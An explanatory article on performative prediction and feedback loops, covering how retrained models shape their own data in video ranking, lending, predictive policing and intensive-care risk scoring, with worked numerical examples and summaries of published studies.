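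An operator can measure β from two retraining steps, which involve three successive versions of the model, if nothing else has changed. The versions don't have to be near convergence. In the first column, the first retraining raises the prediction by 1 and the second raises it by 0.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = 0.5. With a penalty, the operator multiplies this ratio by 1 + δ. In the last column the changes are 0.5 and 0.375, so β = 2 × 0.375/0.5 = 1.5.

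An operator who knows β can also calculate the stable prediction without a penalty, αf*/(1 − β), and deploy it right away. Hardt points out that this saves many rounds of retraining. But it is a bad idea when β is above 1. With β = 1.5, the formula gives −2f*, so the best videos get the lowest predictions. This model is technically stable, because the low predictions would bury good videos and reduce their watch time enough to make the predictions correct.

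An ordinary accuracy check does not detect any of this. Once the model in the first column has settled, it predicts 2 and people watch for 2 on average, so it has no systematic error. Yet only half of that watch time comes from the video itself, and the rest comes from the prediction. With β = 0.9, the prediction settles at 10, of which 9 comes from the model's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate are always consistent with their predictions. Similarly, part of a perfectly calibrated default model's accuracy could come from the interest rates the lender charged.

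Probabilities cannot grow without limit, so a runaway prediction moves ever closer to certainty instead. Hardt shows that the same rule applies on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If an outcome would have a 73% chance when the model predicted 50%, then with β = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction settles at 88%. With β = 1.5, it rises from 50% to 73%, 92%, 99.1% and onward toward 100%.

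### How strong the influence is in practice

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice", mainly because people act on thresholds. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some level, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a patient is treated. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduation jumps at the cutoff that marks students as needing help.

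The theorem can still apply when there is a threshold. An individual student's outcome jumps when their score crosses the cutoff, but if scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few students across it, and the distribution for the whole state can change gradually. In the traffic example, the jump remains because every driver sees the same prediction. But a threshold can make influence strong wherever many people have scores near the cutoff.

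The strength of this effect also depends on the operator's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A traffic service with millions of users can create a jam by itself, which a small competitor can't do. In a simple economic model, performative power falls to zero once two firms offer interchangeable services. A small lender whose applicants can easily go elsewhere may therefore have little influence on who defaults, but a company whose credit scores most lenders use could have a lot.

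Measuring the influence outside such a model takes planning. An operator can record each prediction along with the outcome, then estimate how the outcome depends on the prediction for otherwise similar people. But the prediction is normally calculated from those people's characteristics, so similar people get similar predictions, which makes the comparison difficult. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the estimate can work if the operator has added suitable random variation to predictions, or if the system gives only a few distinct outputs. It can fail if predictions vary smoothly and contain no randomness. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) therefore proposes detecting influence through deliberate interventions. A video platform can easily vary the order of videos at random, but a lender would have to give some borrowers a different interest rate from the one its model recommends.

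If the influence is strong, a cleverer method of finding a stable model may not help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the problem becomes hard almost as soon as the contraction argument fails. In general, finding even an approximately stable model is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which computer scientists doubt can be done efficiently.

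Farina and Perdomo found a way around this by having the operator pick at random from several models. The mixture counts as stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. On the congested road, the service could predict 0.50 on half of the days and 0.51 on the others. The road is jammed on the 0.50 days and clear on the 0.51 days, so the average squared error is 0.255. Predicting 0.50 every day, with the same outcomes, would have given an error of 0.25, which is hardly better.

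Many ordinary learning methods produce such a mixture without anyone planning it. They do so if they have no regret, meaning that their average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo show that for convex losses this is enough, however the population responds. If the navigation service retrains on all past days rather than only the last one, the oscillation dies out and its predictions approach 0.5, running 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on.

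The mixture has not made the service useful, though, because the road is either clear or jammed each day, and a prediction near 0.5 is always off by about 0.5. A guarantee of stability only compares the mixture with other models on the same data. It is also no comfort to an applicant who learns that a lender's random choice of model decided the application.

Reaching a stable mixture also takes many releases. The original method needs a number of releases that grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε now stands for the permitted shortfall from perfect stability. Farina and Perdomo reduced this to roughly d × log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters, and proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. For 20 parameters and a shortfall of 0.01, that is about 90 releases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform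 might manage a few dozen releases a year. A bank that updates its underwriting model once a year would need about 90 years, and its borrowers would have changed for other reasons by then.

### Whether a stable signal exists

Hardt's result holds even when a model strongly influences the outcome, as long as some part of the outcome is beyond its influence. That assumption seems reasonable for videos, since people would presumably prefer some over others whatever order they appeared in. In Hardt's example, clicks on a site depend 90% on display order and only 10% on quality, and Hardt concludes that repeated retraining will still eventually settle on ranking by quality.

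Predictions can take a long time to approach the true signal. If developers care only about the ranking, they can rescale the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining instead of using a penalty. Hardt treats the list of predictions as a direction and measures its angle from the true signal. An angle of 0° means that the predictions match the signal except for scale, and 90° means that they are unrelated to it. With the 90/10 split, the tangent of half the angle shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so an angle that starts at 90° is guaranteed to fall below 10° within 24 rounds. That is about half a year of weekly retraining or six years of quarterly retraining.

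A more serious problem is that influence may differ between items. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and gets little benefit from promotion, with β = 0.2. Another has a quality of 0.8 but comes from a channel whose fans click on whatever the site shows them, so β = 0.6. Without a penalty, the better video settles at 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the worse one at 0.8/0.4 = 2. Retraining converges and every prediction is accurate, but the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formulas cover this case. With a penalty of δ = 2, the settled predictions are 0.36 and 0.33, which puts the better video first again. But a developer would need some idea of how β varies to know how large the penalty must be.

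The stable signal also may not be worth finding, because it includes anything that affects the outcome independently of the model. On a video site, it could equally be quality or the appeal of a misleading headline. In lending, it would include the effects of past discrimination on people's ability to repay.

Hardt requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, although the proportions may change in any way. A lender that refuses all applicants of some kind violates this condition, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid. Language models trained partly on text written by earlier models can satisfy the condition, and a steady share of human-written text then serves as the stable signal.

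### When the world moves too

The theory so far lets only the model change the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes such internal shifts from external ones, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Real operators face both, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them into one formula. Writing w for the weight of the outside world, the distribution in round t is:

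Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ) D(θ) + wₜPₜ

Here Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect and that may change from round to round. Setting w = 0 gives the original theory, and setting w = 1 gives ordinary drift.

Outside influence makes retraining more stable because it dilutes the model's own effect. If a share w of the data comes from the outside component, the contraction factor falls from εS/C to (1 − w)εS/C. When the original factor is 1.25, the theorem does not guarantee that retraining converges. If 40% of the data comes from the outside component, the factor falls to 0.75, and each retraining moves the model closer to the stable one.

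But the stable model now moves too. If it shifts by up to one unit between rounds and the factor is 0.75, the live model can lag behind it by up to four units in the long run. So retraining keeps the live model close to the stable one when conditions drift slowly, but not when they change sharply every round.

Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to part of the data and let simulated applicants adjust the inputs that a person could change. They then added up how much each model's loss exceeded that of the stable model for that round. When the outside component jumped at random every round, retraining did better the faster that component's weight shrank. When the outside component stayed fixed, a large weight helped. The results agree with the theory, as expected from a simulation that follows its assumptions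 quite closely, but they don't show how real applicants respond to a lender's model.

Outside drift also distorts the two-step measurement of β. In the example with β = 0.5, if the stable signal rose from 1 to 1.2 between the first and second retraining, the predictions would be 0, 1 and 1.7 instead of 0, 1 and 1.5. The calculation would then give β = 0.7, and an operator would overestimate the model's influence. If the signal instead fell to 0.8, the estimate would be 0.3.

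### Runaway loops and stable ones

Much of the public concern about feedback loops is that they will keep reinforcing themselves. The standard example is predictive policing, where patrols keep returning to the same district because police record more crime where they patrol. The stability results do not rule this out. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution of data, regardless of which models came before. But police records accumulate, and a default can stay on a borrower's file for years. Farina and Perdomo extend the stability guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of models, but only for mixtures of models, and a stable mixture may still be bad.

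Whether a feedback loop amplifies changes does not determine whether it is stable. Pagan and colleagues note that a loop can amplify a change and still settle, for example because some quantity reaches its maximum. A loop that counteracts changes can overshoot and oscillate, as on the congested road.

Their own simulations of a recommendation system with 1,000 users reached a stable state in each case below, but the results for users were very different. In one, the system recommended an item only to people it expected to like it, and those who got no recommendation left. New users tended to resemble those who stayed, and the group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, recommendations changed what people liked, and the two groups' tastes became more extreme and further apart.

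In a third simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, but each recommendation gave it accurate new information about what those users wanted, and the bias disappeared. An operator who checked only whether the predictions had stopped changing could not tell this site from the one where a group had shrunk to 8.9% of users and stayed there.

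## When a system sees only the outcomes it went looking for

Feedback is selective when the operator records outcomes only for cases on which the system acted in a certain way. A lender that turns down an applicant, for example, does not find out whether that person would have repaid the loan, whereas a video site that recommends the wrong video can see that the viewer did not click.

Selective feedback differs from performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome. A lender's refusal may not affect how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, but it prevents the lender from learning whether they would have. Selective feedback and performativity can occur together, but selective feedback alone can mislead retraining. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that one round of retraining on only accepted cases can put a model as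 far from the correct one as its parameters allow, even if the model has no influence on the population.

Predictive policing, the standard example of a runaway loop, is a case of selective feedback. The software uses records of past crime to recommend where patrols should go, but those records partly reflect where earlier patrols went.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined this problem using drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

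Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. The forecasts did not affect the records in this simulation, so there was no feedback loop. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm then forecast a growing share of crime in the places it was already targeting.

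The 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigated PredPol, pointed out that the study did not involve actual predictions. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent comparison. Lum added that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, which is correct because the second simulation only requires patrols to find extra crime. But how much extra crime they find probably depends on the offence, since officers can find drugs by searching people but mostly hear about burglaries from the victims.

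### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed such a loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, a police department has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn represents the department's records, with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. In the first version of the model, no other crimes enter the records.

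Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but A has 60% of the records. A then gets 60% of the patrols on average, and so 60% of the new records. Its expected share of the records stays at 60% rather than moving towards the correct 50%.

Chance moves the share, especially early on. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first discovered crime gives one area two thirds of the balls, which makes that area the likelier source of the next one. As the urn fills up, each new ball matters less and the share settles down. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape here depends only on the two starting counts. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, 95% of runs end with A receiving between 29% and 71% of patrols.

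Two copies of the software with the same code and starting data, used in the same city, can therefore send patrols to very different places, which limits what anyone could predict from disclosed training data. Larger starting counts make the copies' results more similar, but only by preserving the historical split. Ensign and colleagues used two areas of Oakland with 609 and 379 past incidents. Even if both areas had the same true crime rate, the first would end up with between 59% and 65% of patrols in 95% of runs. By contrast, an officer who chose between the areas by tossing a fair coin each day would eventually produce records split 50/50.

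Unequal crime rates make the long-run result more extreme. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A then has 47.6% of the crime. But if A also gets 47.6% of the patrols, it produces only about 45% of the new records, because it has both fewer visits and fewer crimes per visit. Its share of patrols then falls, which lowers its share of new records further. Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols eventually go to B.

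Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in B. Ignoring chance, the number of records in B grows in proportion to the number in A raised to the power 1.1. If each area started with 100 records, A's share would fall to 25% only after the department had recorded about 24 million crimes. Patrols concentrate much faster if old records expire, because each new record then carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two pairs of Oakland areas that had larger gaps in crime rates than A and B, giving each record a 1% chance of being removed per round. In each pair, patrols converged on the area with more crime over 1,000 simulated days.

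### When residents also report crime

Residents' reports can restrain the loop because they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. Let d be the weight the department gives to crimes that officers discover, and 1 − d the weight it gives to reports. Ensign and colleagues assume that both kinds of record reflect the true crime rates. If A gets a share x of the patrols, new records from A arrive in proportion to 0.10 × (dx + 1 − d), and those from B in proportion to 0.11 × (d(1 − x) + 1 − d). The share settles when new records are split in the same way as patrols:

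x / (1 − x) = 0.10 × (dx + 1 − d) / [0.11 × (d(1 − x) + 1 − d)]

Solving for x gives:

| Weight of discovered crime | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.8 | 43.0% |
| 0.95 | 29.0% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0% |

With equal weights, A gets only 1.2 percentage points less than its share of crime. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasize that reports do not remove the error, but in this example even a modest weight on reports keeps it small. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. In the first Oakland pair, the busier area has 56.7% of the crime and would get about 60% of patrols with equal weights. By this reasoning, the loop should be weak for burglary and strong for drug possession, unless people in some areas report much less crime than others.

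### Correcting the records

A department can break the loop by discarding some of the crimes its officers discover. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that goes to the other area. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols over 1,000 days. With the same crime rates as before, the numbers are:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
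| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of keeping a record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The records are now in the correct ratio of 10 to 11. This works for any split of patrols as long as both areas get some. If A gets a share x of the patrols, the expected number of records kept from A is proportional to x × 0.10 × (1 − x), and the number from B to (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels out of the ratio.

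The method discards most of the data, here 82 of 101 discovered crimes. A department could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by the chance of a visit, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 11/0.1 = 110 for B. Survey statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting, and Ensign and colleagues describe their method as a version of it. Residents' reports don't need this correction because they don't depend on patrols.

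Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The allocation of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the correction, while with it the allocation still fluctuated noisily, but around the true ratio of crime. The developers would not have to change the algorithm, since the correction only filters its inputs.

But the correction accounts only for how often officers visit an area. If officers search people more aggressively in A, they will find more crimes per visit there, and the corrected records will still exaggerate A's share. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not match true crime rates. The correction also can't help if patrols never visit an area.

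In another simulation, *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) found that the chance of discovering crimes outside the forecast hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how unequally patrols were distributed between districts, more than any other factor tested. The paper suggests sending some officers to places the software does not recommend.

### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

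The strongest reply to these simulations comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, which ran from 2011 to 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas, made by either an algorithm or the department's own analysts, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested (p = 0.70).

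Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per hundred crimes were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 in the third. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect on who gets arrested, at least compared with analysts' maps. It does not show that either kind of map was fair, and Brantingham and colleagues say they could not tell whether the arrests were biased.

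The trial also did not test the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, for which the urn model predicts a weak loop, and Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that leave more to officers' discretion. They also did not measure whether patrols became more concentrated over time. That would have been difficult, because the trial used both kinds of map in the same places on different days, so any effect on the records could carry over from one to the other. Brantingham and Mohler had also co-written the 2015 study of the trial's effect on crime. Several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.

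In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) studied concentration directly, but again in a simulation. Using real crime records from Baltimore, they followed three methods for 300 simulated days. One was PredPol's algorithm. The other two were versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest, with one version using a month of records and the other about a year. The researchers tried eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

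Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under hot-spot policing based on one month of records, and in three under hot-spot policing based on the longer records. But averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven settings and, by the study's measures, also the fairest in most. Replacing PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing would therefore not necessarily solve the problem. However, PredPol's bias tended to grow faster, so its advantage might not last.

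The direction of the bias depended on which crime records were used. PredPol increasingly favoured sending officers to Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. With all crimes included, most of the places it over-policed, relative to their share of crime, were White. Racial gaps sometimes narrowed for a while as policing moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. The two-area model, with its steady runaway, may therefore be too simple to describe a real city.

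Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened, so their simulation left out any existing bias in police records. The Oakland study had started from that bias. Semsar and colleagues also assumed that residents everywhere report 40% of crimes. In an earlier simulation they describe, based on Bogotá, districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. Restricting a system to victims' reports can therefore weaken the feedback loop and still leave some areas underprotected.

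Police forces continue to consider such software. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK workshop in which three groups of police officers, community representatives and academics rated hot-spot forecasting. All three judged it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The paper reports that UK guidance contains little about how to evaluate such tools for racial disparities, and that forces rarely carry out such evaluations or publish the results.

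### Applicants who never get to repay

Researchers often call selective feedback the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome. It affects many decisions besides lending. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of an employer, who sees job performance only for the people it hired. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail decisions, no one can see whether a detained defendant would have come to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data makes a narrower prediction than its developers intended. A credit model, for instance, learns to predict how likely people are to repay if someone has already judged them worth lending to.

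A lender gets the data to correct only some of its model's mistakes. In the earlier loan example, the lender refused 80 of every thousand applicants because the model gave them a 25% chance of default. Suppose the true figure is 10%. With a gain of $1,000 on a good loan and a loss of $4,000 on a default, each of those loans would have earned $500 on average, but the lender never finds out. If the model had instead predicted 10% for people whose true risk was 25%, the lender would have approved them, lost money and had the data to correct the model.

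Valdrighi and colleagues use an extreme example in their proof. All applicants repay, but the lender does not know this. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and the rest are of another. The simple model's predictions for the two types must add up to 100%, so if it predicts a 90% chance of repayment for one, it predicts 10% for the other. A lender that approves only the smaller type sees every loan repaid, so it raises its prediction for that type as far as the model allows. This lowers its prediction for the refused majority by the same amount. A more flexible model would not have to make this mistake, but it would still have no data on the majority.

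Selective feedback also distorts test scores. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the loans it had approved. Tests on past borrowers led the lender to expect 1.4% of newly approved applicants to default, but 21% did.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had unusually good real data, from the online lender Monedo in Spain:

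| Applications | Number | Seriously late on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The random approvals show what the whole pool of applicants was like. Tests that used only accepted borrowers typically missed the model's true AUC by about 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.01 by including the refused applicants with simulated outcomes. They used an existing model's prediction as each refused applicant's chance of default, drew outcomes at random from those chances, calculated the AUC, and averaged it over many repetitions. This can work even with imperfect predictions, but predictions that are badly wrong for some group will also distort the test for that group.

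### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders can also train a model on estimated outcomes, which is known as reject inference. The simplest version assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Another version, reweighting, leaves the refused applicants out but gives more weight to borrowers who resemble them. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more selective method. It sets aside refused applicants very different from past borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those very similar, because they add little. A simple model then assigns outcomes to some of the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data.

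On the random sample from Monedo, the results were:

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Assume all would default | 0.668 |
| Leave them out | 0.798 |
| Reweight similar borrowers | 0.804 |
| Estimate outcomes selectively | 0.817 |

The best reject inference method gives a modest gain, and the crudest is much worse than using none. This is unsurprising because reject inference extends patterns found among borrowers to people the lender refused, without adding any new outcomes.

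A lender can estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by looking at borrowers with the same recorded facts. This is reasonable if past decisions used only those facts, because the two groups should then default at similar rates. Statisticians call the refused applicants' outcomes missing at random in this case, even though the lender did not choose at random. But if staff overruled the model because of something they did not record, such as a court judgment for debt, the rates may differ. Kozodoi and colleagues note that a lender usually can't tell from its data whether this happened. The method also requires lenders to keep the files of people they turned away, which raises privacy concerns.

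Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. One loan officer may approve an applicant whom a stricter colleague would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies how to learn from such differences in existing records. This approach is less useful to a lender that applies one model and one threshold to everybody, and it cannot help with applicants whom every officer would refuse.

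### Lending at random to learn

The most direct solution is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. In the loan example, the lender might approve a random 10% of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 25%, or eight of every thousand people who apply. When the lender retrains the model, it should count each of these loans ten times, because each stands for ten applicants. The same weighting corrects for uneven patrols.

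Learning this way takes time and money. To estimate the group's default rate to within about five percentage points, the lender needs around 288 such loans, which requires 36,000 applicants. If the true rate is 25%, as the model predicted, the lender loses $250 per loan, or $72,000 in total. If the true rate is 10%, it has been forgoing $40,000 in profit for every thousand applicants. The lender has to wait two years for a complete answer because its model predicts default over that period.

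Approving applicants at random from the whole pool can cost much more. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample very costly, because it includes high-risk applicants a lender would normally turn down. At Monedo, two thirds of the randomly approved borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. A default can also damage the borrower's credit record. Random approval might also give a loan to only one of two people with identical files. In bail decisions, the same kind of experiment would mean releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous, or detaining people at random.

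A lender can limit the risk by experimenting only on borderline cases. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African company that did this with four-month loans at 200% annual interest. Loan officers first excluded the applicants they considered egregiously uncreditworthy, which left 787 people, according to the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action. A computer then randomly chose some of them for the officers to approve. The officers complied only 53% of the time, partly because their pay discouraged risky loans.

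Karlan and Zinman found that the loans appeared profitable, though much less so than the company's usual ones. This supports the managers' suspicion that their staff had been too strict. Six to twelve months later, applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress and depression, although J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials, later reported fewer symptoms of depression among men. The company told neither group of applicants that chance had played a part in its decision.

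## Retraining medical models on patients they helped to treat

A hospital usually finds out what happened to every patient its model scored, so it is missing fewer outcomes than a lender. But it sees each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received, and the model may have influenced that treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposite loops that can result. When a warning leads to successful treatment, the predicted harm does not occur and the model looks wrong. The model can also look right because doctors, given a forecast of a poor outcome, withheld a treatment that would have helped and the patient did badly.

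### Warnings that work

One of their examples is a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors respond to a high prediction with fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the drop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients and that treatment halves it. Then 20 patients develop low blood pressure instead of 40, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might switch the model off, even though its warnings had prevented 20 cases.

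Retraining can make matters worse. If the model's inputs do not include the treatment, the retrained version predicts a 20% risk for the same kind of patient. Doctors who treat only patients above 30% then stop treating them, and 40 in 100 develop low blood pressure again. The next retraining raises the prediction back to 40%. Like the navigation service that alternated between predicting a clear road and a jam, the model keeps predicting the previous period's risk, which no longer applies because doctors have changed whom they treat.

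Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the problem to doctors acting on a score, which makes the score one of the causes of the outcome. A new score fitted to those outcomes is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one, because doctors no longer receive the old score's warnings. Scotland has had to consider this problem when replacing its existing risk scores with a new national one. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the new score, which was built from the records of about 4.8 million residents.

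Even a hospital's first machine-learning model can have this problem, because staff may have used simpler warning scores for years. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can give paradoxical results if they ignore the warning systems already in place.

### Forecasts that lead to less treatment

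Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the opposite loop with ECMO, a form of heart-lung support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might reasonably offer it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. In their hypothetical example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years, the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the predicted survival falls to 0%.

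The new prediction may accurately describe what happens to these patients without ECMO, but a doctor who reads it as their chance of survival with ECMO will be badly misled. The original model already excluded them, so retraining does not change the decision at first, but it does make the decision harder to reverse. If the hospital later lowered its cutoff to 5%, these patients would qualify for ECMO under the original model but not under the retrained one. The hospital would also fail to notice if better ECMO technology had improved their chances.

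A prediction of death does not show whether treatment is worthwhile. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but may help a stem-cell transplant patient whose risk of death is just as high.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

The best-known attempt to measure these effects used records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, did not deploy any models. They took past patients and changed some of the recorded outcomes, to mimic what might have happened if doctors had acted on a model's predictions. They simulated three situations:

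| Situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9–39% of specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then develops one that predicts death | 8–15% of specificity |
| Doctors act on both models at the same time | 1–28% of effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly labels as negative. The researchers set every threshold to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome, so a worse model produced more false alarms instead of missing more cases.

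The losses in the table are relative, but an earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives absolute figures. To simulate retraining, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods, fitted a model to one period and applied it to the next. They then took the deaths it had correctly predicted, changed a set share of them to survivals, and retrained the model on the altered records. With only 5% of those deaths prevented, specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 without the model's influence. Among 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560.

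This effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients. It also seems to come from an unusually bad period, since specificity without any influence averaged 0.60 over all the retrainings. The average fell to 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Preventing ten times as many deaths made the loss only about 60% larger, which suggests that something else contributed.

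One possible cause is neglect, which the simulation also represented by turning 1% of correctly predicted survivals into deaths, as if those patients had received less attention because of a low score. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, that would add about four deaths, all among patients the model had scored as low risk. A threshold that has to catch 90% of deaths can miss only about ten, so four more such deaths can lower it considerably and cause many false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining also damaged models when there was little or no neglect, but their main figures do not separate the two effects.

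In the second situation, one model can spoil the data used to train another. Of 1,074 deaths in the New York training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within three days. A model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries also helps prevent some of those deaths, so the records contain more patients who looked very ill and survived. When use of the kidney model prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, the records contained 18 fewer deaths, and the specificity of the new mortality model fell from 0.63 to 0.58. The mortality model's developers might not know that a kidney model had been in use.

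The result for two simultaneous models depends heavily on how the researchers defined a valid prediction. When a doctor acted on one model's prediction, they counted the other model's prediction for that patient as invalid, because the patient's condition had changed. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that were both valid and correct. But a prediction counted as invalid can still be correct, so the loss of up to 28% may overstate how many predictions were misleading. Hospitals can reduce the problem by running every model again after treatment changes, although that requires new measurements.

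Vaid and colleagues concluded that no updating method seems to work everywhere. They advised developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital where they plan to use a model, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

### Mistakes that return as data

Most of the altered records in that study represented successful warnings, but *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated what happens when doctors believe a wrong prediction. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die, so the doctor switches to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure the patient. The patient dies, the hospital records a death that the model seems to have predicted correctly, and the next version is trained on that record.

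Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with full treatment and 100 would die anyway. A model predicts death for 70 of the 100 and, wrongly, for 180 of the 900. If doctors withhold full treatment from everyone it flags, all 250 die, and every prediction of death will look correct in the records. A model retrained on those records will flag even more patients like the 180.

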